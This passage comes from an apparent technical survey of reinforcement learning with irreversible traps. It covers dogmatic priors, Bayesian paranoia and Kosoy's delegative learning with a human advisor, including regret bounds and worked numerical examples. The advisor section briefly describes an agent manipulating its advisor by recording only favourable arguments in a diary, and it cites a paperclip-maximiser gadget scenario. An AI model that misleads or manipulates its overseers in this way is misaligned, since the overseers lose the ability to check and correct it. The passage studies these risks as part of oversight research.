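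Planning is hard because the agent might learn so many different things. In a deterministic MDP, an observation either rules out a hypothesis or is consistent with it. A planner can therefore treat each combination of a state and a set of remaining hypotheses as one situation. With 10 states, there are 30 situations for two hypotheses, about 10 million for 20 and about 10³¹ for 100. Two or three hypotheses are manageable, but no known method runs in time polynomial in the number of hypotheses.

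The corridor of switches from the previous section illustrates how much value an efficient algorithm may have to give up. Each of M equally probable hypotheses names settings for three different switches, any one of which opens the door. As γ approaches one, the Bayes-optimal policy opens the door under as many hypotheses as possible. An agent that sets every switch at random fails under a given hypothesis with probability 1/8, so its value tends to 0.875. If some list of settings opens the door under every hypothesis, the best policy is worth 1. Even then, by a known theorem about 3-SAT, it is NP-hard to find a list that works for more than a fraction 7/8 + δ of the hypotheses, for any fixed δ above zero. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more value than random settings give.

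All these results concern the worst case. Planners that approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour by simulating a sample of possible futures have done well on an exploration task built from real data about mushrooms. Posterior sampling did poorly on the same task because it ignores risk.

### Bayesian paranoia

Even with unlimited computing power, a Bayes-optimal agent can do badly in its actual environment. Kosoy calls one such failure "Bayesian paranoia". If an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and so never learns otherwise. This hypothesis is simple, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses may give it considerable weight.

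Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step with its arm down. If lifting the arm is harmless, each lift gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the first lift ends all reward forever. The agent assigns probability 0.6 to the deadly hypothesis, so lifting the arm has an expected value of 0.4 and the agent keeps it down. Its observations with the arm down don't help it tell whether lifting is deadly, so the probability stays at 0.6. If lifting is harmless, the agent's regret is 0.5 at every γ.

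Patience would help only if the punishment were temporary. If the agent lost at most 1,000 steps of reward by lifting the arm, it would try it at any γ above about 0.9989.

The more reward the agent already gets, the less suspicion it takes to stop it from lifting its arm. If it gets s per step with its arm down, it refuses to lift the arm whenever the deadly hypothesis has a probability above 1−s. At s = 0.99, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough, but the agent then forgoes at most 0.01 per step. An agent that gets very little reward keeps its arm down only if its suspicion is very strong.

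### Dogmatic priors

A prior can supply suspicion of any strength and attach it to any behaviour, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved for agents like AIXI. Their construction starts from a universal mixture ξ, which is a Bayes mixture that gives every computable environment a positive probability, and from any computable policy π. It then goes as follows:

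1. Define a new environment ν. While the agent acts as π would, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. From the agent's first departure from π, ν gives reward 0 forever.
2. Form a new mixture in which the weights of ν and ξ are in the ratio 1 to ε. For ε = 0.01, the new environment has probability 0.990 and the old mixture 0.0099.
3. Let the agent follow π. The predictions of ν and ξ agree along the way, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, however long the agent continues.
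4. Compare the agent's options. A departure from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most 0.0099.

The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. The name can mislead, since the new mixture still gives every computable environment a positive probability and so is non-dogmatic in the sense of the previous section.

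Suppose the bird with three levers knows that Lever 3 releases seeds with probability 0.3, and let π be the policy of staying on Lever 3. With ε = 0.01, the bird never leaves, because staying is worth 0.3 and leaving is worth at most 0.0099. In an ordinary world where Lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9, the bird's regret is 0.6 at every γ. But its Bayesian regret is below 0.007, because its prior assigns the ordinary worlds a total probability of only 0.0099.

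Leike and Hutter give another example in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If π gets every third bit right, an agent with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average reward of 1/3, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent with a horizon of one step avoids this because it considers only the next reward, so it has nothing to lose by departing from π when it expects π to guess wrong. The first reward it earns by doing so shows that the threat was false.

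Leike later gave a second construction, in which every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates. If each twin starts with 99 times the weight of its original, the agent can learn a lot about which pair it is in, but the ratio within each pair stays at 99 to 1 until the agent deviates from π.

The construction requires environments with traps. Leike and Hutter note an exception for MDPs in which the agent can always recover, provided its effective horizon grows without limit. This is consistent with the theorem that the Bayes-optimal family learns any learnable class under every non-dogmatic prior. Adding the punishing environment to a class of bandits makes the class unlearnable, so the theorem no longer applies.

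Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. A universal prior typically gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, and changing the language changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. The choice can matter more for an agent, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter regard the languages behind their dogmatic priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory general test for naturalness. One proposed test is that each language should be able to run the other's programs with only a few extra bits. A dogmatic language can pass this test when π is simple. For ε = 0.01, it can run ordinary programs with 7 extra bits. The number of extra bits the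 ordinary language needs to run dogmatic programs is roughly the length of a description of π, ε and the ordinary language, which is small if π is simple.

For any computable policy, even "do nothing", some universal prior makes that policy's average value almost the best possible. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for one universal prior can also score close to the minimum under another. Bayes-optimality therefore measures how well an agent plans with its beliefs, and it rules out hardly any behaviour unless we also specify which beliefs are acceptable.

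A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard needs no prior, but it doesn't help to judge agents, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments. If another policy first chooses a different action after some history, there is a computable environment that leads to that history and then gives reward 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The other policy therefore does worse in that environment.

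### Exploration as a remedy

In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (2017), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues argue that the problem arises because a Bayesian agent does not explore enough to lose the bias of its prior. They recommend posterior sampling, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents it as a way to alleviate the problem.

Posterior sampling would free the bird, because about once in every 101 draws the bird would draw an ordinary world and then try another lever. But it would also try another lever if the others really were deadly. The bird's prior gives that case probability 0.99, so under that prior, exploring raises its Bayesian regret from below 0.007 to about 0.3 as γ approaches one.

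Leike and colleagues themselves mention another weakness of posterior sampling. It almost never takes an action that the agent already knows to be inferior, even when that is the best way to learn. The safe test from the previous section is such an action. A far-sighted Bayes-optimal agent runs the test, but a posterior sampler never does, because the optimal policy under either hypothesis about the buttons is to press the good one at once. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6, the posterior sampler draws the wrong hypothesis and ruins itself with probability 0.48.

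### Restricting the prior to favourable environments

Kosoy considered replacing regret bounds with Bayes-optimality, but thought this was the wrong approach. One reason was that efficient algorithms with nearly Bayes-optimal value were known only for certain learnable classes. The other reasons concern what intelligence is.

Kosoy holds that an intelligent agent's success in our world should not be a coincidence. People worry that a hostile AI would very likely kill them in this universe, not just on average across possible universes. Intelligent animals have outcompeted those that rely on instinct, and evolution produced general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. Kosoy finds these facts easier to explain if intelligence works in all or most environments than if it works only on average over a very broad range of them.

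The commenter replied that many priors arise through evolution and the ones that do well survive, so it is no coincidence that an animal's prior fits its world. But the commenter granted that we need to explain why some simple prior does well in our universe, which Bayesian theory does not do for agents with limited computing power.

Kosoy also argues that some optimism seems to be part of rationality and has a good track record. The first scientists to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. As far as Kosoy knows, serious worries of this kind began with the atom bomb, which Edward Teller suggested might ignite the atmosphere, and arose again with a particle collider. By then, physicists knew enough to name specific dangers. This record is weaker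 evidence than it seems, because if one of the experiments had destroyed the world, nobody would be around to discuss it.

The proposal is to limit the prior to environments in which such optimism is justified. Kosoy suggested that humanity avoids traps mainly because it lives in a favourable environment and in some sense knows this. It has been hard for one person or a small group to lead everyone into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history would then resemble episodic learning, with each life as an episode.

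Kosoy also sketched a more demanding version with a sequence of increasingly powerful learners, such as evolution, humanity and individual people. The first learner rarely falls into traps even though it knows almost nothing. After it has explored for a while, the second learner can use the first one's findings and also rarely falls into traps, and the same holds for each later learner. Each new layer of reality is safe to explore for a learner that has studied the layers before it.

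*Breaking the Optimizer's Curse* supports this with the example of lava. An agent with one life that explored by trial and error would soon destroy itself in a world full of hidden fatal mistakes. But lava glows and gives off great heat, so an agent that once burnt itself on a candle can guess that lava is a larger and more dangerous kind of fire. Looking at lava from a distance is a safe test in the previous section's sense. This test makes a class of environments learnable only if looking is safe in every environment in the class and the warning signs are reliable.

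The commenter didn't expect our world to be of this kind and objected to treating algorithms that rely on the assumption as safe to run. Most species have gone extinct. Humanity has so far avoided destroying the ozone layer with CFCs, and avoided nuclear war, by thinking as well as by learning from experience. Exploring the present layer fully would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. The commenter concluded that guarantees in the limit suit bounded optimisation problems but not steering a civilisation.

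Kosoy answered that people had learned enough from earlier layers to know that nuclear war is a bad idea, and that the aim was to describe environments in which agents regularly gain such knowledge in time. The case of CFCs seemed to Kosoy weak evidence either way. A small group could not easily have used them to destroy humanity, and governments acted only after some damage was visible, which does not help when people must handle a danger correctly the first time.

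Kosoy acknowledged that whether knowledge arrives in time depends on which other environments the agent considers possible, so it is a property of the whole prior and not of any one environment. The assumption may mean only that the prior is learnable. That would leave open which learnable prior to choose, and choosing one that excludes the real environment can be fatal.

Research on regret bounds has continued without settling this choice. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announces a 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy that extends a very general theory of such bounds to hypotheses that only partly describe the environment. These bounds apply to a class of hypotheses chosen in advance.

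Kosoy has also suggested a rule between optimism and paranoia, under which an agent is optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it could resolve only with a large loss. The expanding safety envelope is one attempt to make this precise. The rule would have the bird try an unfamiliar lever in an ordinary bandit and leave an untestable button alone. It would not help the agent that suspects its own left arm, because that agent believes it could lose everything by testing the suspicion.

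### Measuring the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy

Another response is to change the benchmark to the Bayes-optimal policy. An agent's shortfall is that policy's prior-averaged value minus the agent's own, which equals the agent's Bayesian regret minus the least Bayesian regret any policy can achieve. If the prior is learnable, the shortfall goes to zero if and only if Bayesian regret does. The shortfall can still go to zero when the prior is not learnable, and it can distinguish between agents that all fail the original criterion.

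Kolter and Ng (2009) used this benchmark for an algorithm much simpler than Bayes-optimal planning. They proved that, with high probability, it performs within ε of the optimal Bayesian policy after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The guarantee starts only after those steps. An agent that has fallen into a trap by then can still meet it by doing as well as the optimal policy would from inside the trap, so the result does not bound the shortfall counted from the first step.

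Kosoy wants an efficient algorithm that guarantees a minimum value relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, and a matching proof that no efficient algorithm can do much better. Without traps, the algorithm's shortfall should vanish at close to the best possible rate, and small traps should cause only proportionally small losses. Kosoy has no algorithm that achieves this.

One possible measure starts from a fixed baseline policy and asks how much of the available improvement the agent captures:

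(agent's value − baseline value) / (Bayes-optimal value − baseline value).

In the corridor, suppose the baseline agent sets the switches at random and is worth 0.875. If the best policy is worth 1, an agent worth 0.9 captures a fifth of the possible improvement over the baseline. The theorem about 3-SAT implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fifth, or any other fixed positive share, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. A useful guarantee must therefore assume more about the prior or use a weaker baseline.

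### Merging what the agent cannot learn

The shortfall measures how good a policy is, but not how much the agent has learned. An agent that knows from the start which policy is Bayes-optimal has no shortfall, even if following that policy requires gathering data. Kosoy wants to keep a notion of how much data learning takes, and proposes merging hypotheses that the agent can't safely tell apart.

Suppose the agent with the suspicious left arm can choose between two levers while the arm is down. One pays 0.5, and the other either always pays 0.9 or always pays 0.3, with equal probability. The arm is still deadly with probability 0.6, and otherwise lifting it pays 1 each time, so there are four possible environments. The Bayes-optimal agent soon learns which lever is better and never lifts its arm, so its value tends to 0.7 as γ approaches one. An agent that knew its environment would average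 0.82, so the Bayesian regret tends to 0.12.

Suppose we merge the environments that differ only in the effect of lifting the arm. This leaves two hypotheses, one for each possible payoff of the second lever, and in both, lifting the arm is deadly with probability 0.6. Even an agent that knew which hypothesis was true would keep its arm down and average 0.7. Bayesian regret relative to the merged hypotheses therefore goes to zero, and the rate at which it falls measures how quickly the agent learns about the lever.

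The agent's beliefs about what it will observe are the same in both descriptions, and so is its best policy. A division into hypotheses is learnable if being told which hypothesis is true would add nothing to the agent's value in the limit. Kosoy expects an unlearnable prior to typically have many learnable divisions, each representing some of the information the agent can obtain. But merging everything into a single hypothesis always makes regret vanish, since the Bayes-optimal policy then has zero regret by definition. Vanishing regret is therefore informative only if the hypotheses still distinguish something worth learning.

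### An agent that studies its own calculations

Merging hypotheses doesn't make the Bayes-optimal policy easier to find. Kosoy has sketched how a metacognitive agent, one that forms beliefs about its own calculations as well as about the world, might approach that problem.

The sketch starts from an unlearnable prior whose predictions are easy to compute. If the prior covers a short list of small MDPs, for example, Bayes' rule quickly gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history. But the agent can't compute the best plan, so it treats the prediction rule as a program it can run as often as it likes and looks for a simpler description of what the program does. Kosoy calls these descriptions metahypotheses. One might pair a small machine that labels certain actions as safe with a guarantee that safe actions cause no long-term loss.

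The agent then needs two algorithms. The first runs the program on imagined histories to learn which metahypothesis fits. Because these histories are simulated, disasters do no damage and exploration loses no reward. The second uses the metahypothesis to work out a good policy for the real environment, which is feasible because the description is simple.

In the corridor, an agent can imagine as many walks as it likes before setting out, but it can't try every combination of switch settings. Suppose every hypothesis includes at least one switch that opens the door when up. Then the metahypothesis "up is always safe" is correct, and the agent can check it with one imagined walk per hypothesis. If the hypotheses share no such pattern, the agent may find nothing useful, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

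In a more realistic version, the agent keeps studying its beliefs as they change. If its current beliefs ever allow a useful simple description, the agent can exploit it from then on. Kosoy calls such guarantees opportunistic. They also cover some learning about the world, because the agent learns about its physical environment whenever it can do so easily.

Kosoy assumes that running most programs has no irreversible side effects, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. Related theory offers some hope, since a learner can identify an unknown finite-state machine with a polynomial number of questions if it can test the machine on inputs it chooses and receives a counterexample whenever its current guess is wrong. Kosoy suggests that a plan that does worse in simulation than its metahypothesis predicted could provide the counterexample.

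This is still a research proposal, and nobody has proved a bound on the shortfall. Even a complete version would remove only the agent's ignorance of what follows from its beliefs. A metacognitive bird with a dogmatic prior would correctly work out that, given its beliefs, it should stay on Lever 3.

### Testing a claim about all reasonable algorithms

Where traps exist, it is hard to apply Kosoy's claim that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. The agent in the earlier example earns 0.5 with its arm down and believes with probability 0.6 that raising the arm is deadly. Its Bayes-optimal policy has a Bayesian regret of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 at every γ, and no policy does better. If the claim referred to the agent's own prior, no algorithm for this problem would count as reasonable.

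But the natural prior need not be the one the agent uses, so the judgment depends on which priors count as natural. The definition has to exclude a prior that is certain all the other levers are deadly, under which the dogmatic bird would have zero regret. It also has to allow a prior that is certain the arm is deadly, under which the cautious agent would have zero regret.

A better defence of the claim is to let a natural prior contain merged hypotheses, in which lifting the arm is deadly with probability 0.6. The cautious agent's regret then vanishes, and its caution counts as reasonable. But the claim is then weaker than it seemed, because merging the two buttons gives the biased-coin environment from the first section, where an agent can have zero regret and still risk ruin.

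Kosoy also applies the claim to deep reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence that these algorithms learn well comes from games and simulators that restart after each episode. Restarts remove the traps, so success there is evidence of vanishing regret for priors over environments that restart, but little evidence about priors in which some mistakes are permanent.

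## Regret bounds with an advisor

The two-button problem becomes easy if the agent can ask someone who knows which button is deadly. Asking is a safe way to find out, and one advisor can cover many different dangers. Kosoy used this idea to prove a regret bound for environments that have traps and never restart. People already know how to avoid the traps in any task they can do themselves, but much of this knowledge is complicated and partly intuitive. Kosoy therefore finds it more attractive to have a person advise the agent than to write the knowledge into a prior by hand.

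### The advisor

At each step in delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either takes an action itself or lets an advisor choose one. The advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent then observes that action and the next state. Regret counts from the first step, so it includes the full loss from traps.

The environment is a finite MDP. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state s:

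1. The advisor takes only actions in A⁰(s), the set of actions that do not enter a trap.
2. The advisor takes some Blackwell-optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

The second condition excludes advisors who are safe but useless. An advisor who never upgrades the machine avoids traps, but the agent can't learn from them that upgrading is safe.

Even with an ε-sane advisor, the agent can't delegate forever. All three of the bird's levers are safe, so an advisor who picks levers at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/3. A bird that always delegates to this advisor averages 0.57 per step when it could get 0.9, so the agent has to learn to do better than the advisor for its regret to vanish.

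Each of the agent's hypotheses pairs an environment with an advisor policy that is ε-sane in that environment. Under each hypothesis, any action the advisor might take is therefore safe. This lets the agent learn about traps by watching the advisor.

### The algorithm

The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling. It starts with N equally probable hypotheses and has two settings, an interval length L and a probability threshold η.

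1. At the start of each interval of L steps, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current probabilities.
2. At each step, it considers a Blackwell-optimal action that the advisor takes with a probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis.
3. It takes this action if the advisor might take it in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and the advisor's action if there was one. It then discards every hypothesis with a probability below η.

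If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis before the interval ends, it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates to the advisor if no action passes.

The untestable button described earlier replaces a safe reward of 0.5 per step with 0 forever if it is deadly and 1 forever if it is excellent. If the two hypotheses are now equally probable, the lowest possible Bayesian regret without an advisor is about 0.25 when γ is close to one, whether or not the agent presses the button.

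The agent now has an advisor who never presses a deadly button and presses an excellent one with probability 0.1 at each step. When the agent draws the excellent hypothesis, it considers pressing, but delegates because the advisor would never do so if the button were deadly. If the advisor presses, the agent can rule out the deadly hypothesis. Each time the advisor doesn't press, the odds that the button is excellent fall by a tenth. With η = 0.01, the agent discards the excellent hypothesis after 44 delegations without a press. If the button is excellent, this happens with probability 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097. The Bayesian regret then tends to 0.5 × 0.0097 × 0.5, or about 0.0024, as γ approaches one.

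The agent can act in a state without first seeing the advisor act there. One observed action can eliminate hypotheses about the whole environment, which may show that other actions are safe in states that neither the agent nor the advisor has visited.

### Calculated risks

The agent accepts some risk when it discards hypotheses. In the example above, it risks only missing a reward, but in other cases it risks ruin. Suppose that the agent faces the two buttons again, that its press is final, and that the advisor usually waits. At each step, an instrument indicates which button is good and is right with probability 0.8. Once it has indicated A four more times than B, the odds in favour of A are 256 to 1, so the probability that B is the good button is about 0.004. This is below a threshold of 0.01, so the agent discards that hypothesis and may press A without asking, which ruins it in about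 one such case in 257.

Kosoy describes the discarding step as a way to let the agent take calculated risks. Without it, readings from the instrument could never make an action permissible, because they never bring a hypothesis's probability to exactly zero. The agent can discard hypotheses at most N−1 times before it has lost the true one, and each time the probability of losing the true one is at most η. The proof therefore bounds the total probability of losing it by η(N−1).

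### The theorem

Let D be 1/ε plus the number of actions. Let t̄ be the average over the hypotheses of t(γ), the slope that measures how costly a non-fatal error can be. Kosoy's Theorem 1 assumes that γ is above the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis. The agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is then at most

C · [ηN + t̄/L + √((1−γ) · L · ln N / η) + (1−γ) · L · D · ln N / η²],

where C is a fixed constant. This is a bound on Bayesian regret under a uniform prior. The terms cover different kinds of loss:

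- **ηN** covers the cases in which the agent discards the true hypothesis.
- **t̄/L** covers non-fatal errors. An interval may end in a worse state than the best policy would have reached, which loses value of order (1−γ) · t̄. About 1/((1−γ)L) intervals fit into the effective horizon.
- **The square root** covers reward lost by following a wrong hypothesis. Such losses give the agent information about which hypothesis is true, and its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is only ln N.
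- **The last term** covers the effects of delegation.

The agent learns something each time it delegates. Suppose it delegates because the action it was considering fails the check. Under the drawn hypothesis, the advisor takes this action with a probability above ε, while under some other remaining hypothesis the advisor never takes it. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so watching the advisor yields information of at least order ηε. On average, the agent therefore delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times. The proof allows for each delegation to reduce the rewards over a whole interval. The bound has another factor of 1/η because the proof compares the agent with one that draws the true hypothesis, which might have a probability of only η.

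The theorem also limits how often the agent asks. The probability of more than K delegations, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most

C · [ηN + D · ln N / (Kη)].

A lower threshold η makes the agent less likely to lose the true hypothesis, but it also makes the agent delegate more. Kosoy balances the terms by letting η shrink as (1−γ)^(1/4) and L grow as (1−γ)^(−1/4). The average regret is then at most of order

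√N · [(1−γ) · D · (t̄+1) · ln N]^(1/4).

Kosoy's corollary bounds the regret in each environment. Every hypothesis has prior probability 1/N, so this bound is N times the bound on Bayesian regret, with N^(3/2) in place of √N. It still shrinks as (1−γ)^(1/4). With a probability that can be made close to 1, the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring all other factors, an agent with an effective horizon of 100 million steps delegates about 100 times and has a regret of about 0.01.

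The other factors matter a great deal. The table sets C to one and assumes four actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 9.

| Hypotheses N | Horizon at which the bound on average regret is 0.1 | Delegations at that horizon | Horizon at which the bound for each environment is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 million | 190 | 62 million |
| 10 | 320 million | 3,200 | 3.2 trillion |
| 100 | 64 billion | 64,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |

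Apart from a logarithmic factor, the required horizon grows as N² for the average and as N⁶ for each environment. The regret bound also shrinks more slowly than the bound for posterior sampling without traps. Reducing it to a tenth requires a horizon 10,000 times as long, compared with 100 times as long for posterior sampling.

### How much the assumptions demand

Besides γ, a designer has to know or estimate N, ε, the number of actions and t̄ in advance, because the agent's settings depend on them. With ten hypotheses and η fixed at 0.01, the first term of the bound remains 0.1 · C however patient the agent is.

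The regret bound depends only weakly on ε. If the advisor takes an optimal action with probability one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the regret bound rises by a factor of about 10, but the bound on the number of delegations rises by a factor of about 1,000.

A finite list of hypotheses is a stronger restriction. Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) uses the finite-subset theorem to extend learnability to countably many hypotheses, but without a rate. The agent also has to compute the probabilities of its hypotheses, which Plaut and colleagues consider intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite list.

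The advisor must also be available at every step, which is unrealistic if the advisor is a person and the agent acts many times a second. Treating each second as one long action would not help much, because the number of possible long actions grows exponentially with the number of steps in each.

The most demanding assumption is that the advisor never enters a trap. The agent treats anything the advisor might do as safe, so a small lapse by the advisor can lead the agent to disaster. In the machine example, a mild overload destroys the machine with probability 0.01. Suppose the agent also considers it possible that mild overloads are harmless and increase output. If the advisor carelessly overloads the machine once and nothing happens, the agent rules out the hypothesis that overloading is dangerous, since under that hypothesis the advisor would never do it. The agent may then overload the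 machine at every step, which destroys it after about 100 steps on average and loses nearly all the long-run value, even though the advisor's single lapse lost only 0.01 of that value in expectation.

The 2017 essay allows for one kind of unreliable advisor. In "corrupt" states, neither the advisor nor the reward signal can be trusted, for example because someone has tampered with them. The agent treats each corrupt state as inescapable and as having reward 0, which makes corruption an ordinary trap. The guarantee then requires that the advisor never moves from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one.

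### Situations the advisor does not understand

Both conditions on the advisor must hold in every state, including states that the advisor would never have reached alone. A commenter on Kosoy's research agenda doubted that a person could meet this requirement. If an AI is following a plan to build a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors may not know which next step is safe. Rohin Shah made a similar objection in a discussion below *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has built a complicated gadget. If the advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips, delegation doesn't seem to help.

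Kosoy replied that a sensible advisor would not do complicated things without understanding them, so the agent could not either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the advisor would write down the reasoning behind each complicated plan in a diary, which counts as part of the environment. The agent would have to do the same before acting, and could give only explanations that the advisor could have written.

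The diary would also help when the agent hands control to the advisor, because it would record the reasons for the agent's last few actions. An advisor's choices depend on memories and intentions as well as on the visible state of the world. Without those reasons, the advisor might be unable to continue the plan safely, even if the agent had acted exactly as the advisor would have.

Kosoy admitted that the diary does not sufficiently defend against manipulation. The agent could write down every argument for a plan that the advisor might have thought of and leave out every argument against it. Kosoy hoped to strengthen the defence with ideas from AI debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The 2019 theorem includes neither the diary nor debate.

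Shah also asked whether the method is safer than having a person review all of the AI's actions. Kosoy answered that the existing version is roughly a way to make such reviews less frequent, with a rather conservative reviewer. The theorem supports this description, since the agent needs the advisor only on the order of (1−γ)^(−1/4) times. The agent can still earn more reward than the advisor by combining safe actions better, as the bird does when the advisor picks levers at random.

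### Catastrophes the advisor cannot prevent

The first condition is also a problem if a disaster is already on its way. Suppose the machine has a leak that destroys it with probability 0.0001 per step until someone closes the right valve. Waiting one step then loses 0.0001 of long-run value, so waiting enters a trap in the formal sense. An ε-sane advisor would have to start closing the right valve at once, so the agent can't be better than the advisor at preventing disasters. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* concedes that the condition is unrealistic for people and that it rules out using AI to prevent catastrophes they can't prevent themselves.

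Later in 2017, Kosoy relaxed the condition in a variant called catastrophe mitigation. It divides the uncorrupted states into safe ones, where the catastrophe is no longer a threat, and dangerous ones, where it still is. In safe states, the advisor must still avoid every trap. In dangerous states, the environment may cause a catastrophe and the advisor may make a fatal mistake, each with probability up to δ per step.

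Let τ be the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to get from danger to safety. In the most interesting cases, τ is much shorter than the effective horizon, and the average time between catastrophes is too. The regret is then at most of order

δ · τ^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(−3/4).

Suppose the effective horizon is 10¹² steps, δ is 10⁻¹¹ and τ is 16. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.02. An advisor who earned a reward of 1 per step but never reached safety would suffer a catastrophe after 10¹¹ steps on average and have a normalised value of only about 0.09.

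For a fixed δ, however, this bound grows as γ approaches one. It goes to zero only if δ shrinks faster than (1−γ)^(3/4), so the environments have to change along with γ. The result therefore shows that under some conditions the agent almost certainly reaches safety and the advisor almost certainly fails, but it doesn't show that a fixed class of dangerous environments is learnable.

Kosoy's example uses a password of n bits. Entering and confirming the right password makes the world safe, while confirming a wrong one causes a catastrophe. The advisor types and deletes bits at random, but can recognise the right password once it is complete. The agent has a fixed number of hypotheses about what the password is, and it can type a candidate and then delegate to the advisor the decision whether to confirm it.

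Suppose n is 30 and catastrophes happen on average once every n⁵ steps, which is about 24 million. The advisor alone needs on the order of a billion steps to find the password, so a catastrophe will almost certainly come first. With ten candidates, the agent needs only a few hundred steps to type them all, plus some repeated checks. The general bound guarantees much less than this. With a horizon of n⁶ steps, it is of order n^(−1/4), which is 0.43 for n = 30 and falls to 0.1 only at n = 10,000.

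### Learning from a mentor without a prior

Plaut and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) also let an agent ask for help, but their agent has no prior over environments. Its states are points in an n-dimensional space, possibly infinitely many. At each step, the agent decides whether to ask a mentor, who then shows which action they would take in the current state. The agent never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers.

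Regret here compares the agent with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy. Both start from the same state and each act for T steps, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. If the agent enters a trap, its later losses count in full when the mentor avoids the trap, but may not count at all when the mentor enters it too.

The main assumption is local generalisation: replacing the mentor's action in state s with the action the mentor would take in another state s′ changes the probabilities of the next state by at most a constant M times the distance between s and s′. For example, an action that the mentor considers right for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, the assumption requires a description of the states that places these two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know M, but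 it must be able to measure the current state's distance from earlier ones.

The agent also needs to know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. With two actions, the class must have a finite VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of states on which the class contains every possible pattern of choices. The next state must also be unpredictable enough that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. Plaut and colleagues can drop this condition if the class is limited in a stricter sense.

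The agent works as follows:

1. It predicts the mentor's action in the current state from the answers to earlier questions.
2. It looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If this state is farther away than a distance r, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
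4. It also asks at random steps, about k times in total, to improve its predictions.

Suppose n = 2 and T is one million. Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is 100,000, and r to T^(−1/(n+1)), which is 0.01. If we leave out d, σ and logarithmic factors, the agent predicts the wrong action about T/k = 10 times. Each time, either the agent asks the mentor or the mentor has already taken the predicted action in a state within 0.01 of the current one. Each wrong prediction therefore changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.01M, and the 10 changes add up to at most 0.1M. Even if every such change ruined the rest of the agent's run, the expected loss would be at most 0.1M · T.

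In general, regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out other factors. Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average loss and its rate of asking go to zero. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for infinitely many states when mistakes can be permanent. They know of only two earlier papers that used outside help to bound regret in environments with traps, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues. Both papers assume finitely many states.

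The rate becomes very slow as the number of dimensions, n, grows. Reducing the average loss per step to 0.1 requires T = 10⁴ for n = 1, 10⁶ for n = 2 and 10²² for n = 10, because the agent has to ask about every region of the space and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected beforehand could replace many of these questions. They point out that their agent measures distances perfectly, and that recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem.

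The conversion used for posterior sampling turns a total regret of this order at every T into a normalised regret of order (1−γ)^(1/(2n+2)). The bound holds in every environment that meets the assumptions with the same constants. If the mentor is optimal in all of these environments, the agent's Bayesian regret therefore goes to zero as γ → 1 for any prior over them, even though the agent never uses the prior.

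For n = 1, the exponent is 1/4, as in Kosoy's result. But at a horizon of 100 million steps, again ignoring constants, Kosoy's agent asks about 100 times and the agent without a prior about a million times. Kosoy's agent can ask so rarely because one answer may settle what is safe in many distant states. Kosoy's regret bound in Theorem 1 depends on the number of hypotheses, and on the states only through t̄. It contains no term that grows linearly with the number of states, contrary to what Plaut and colleagues write.

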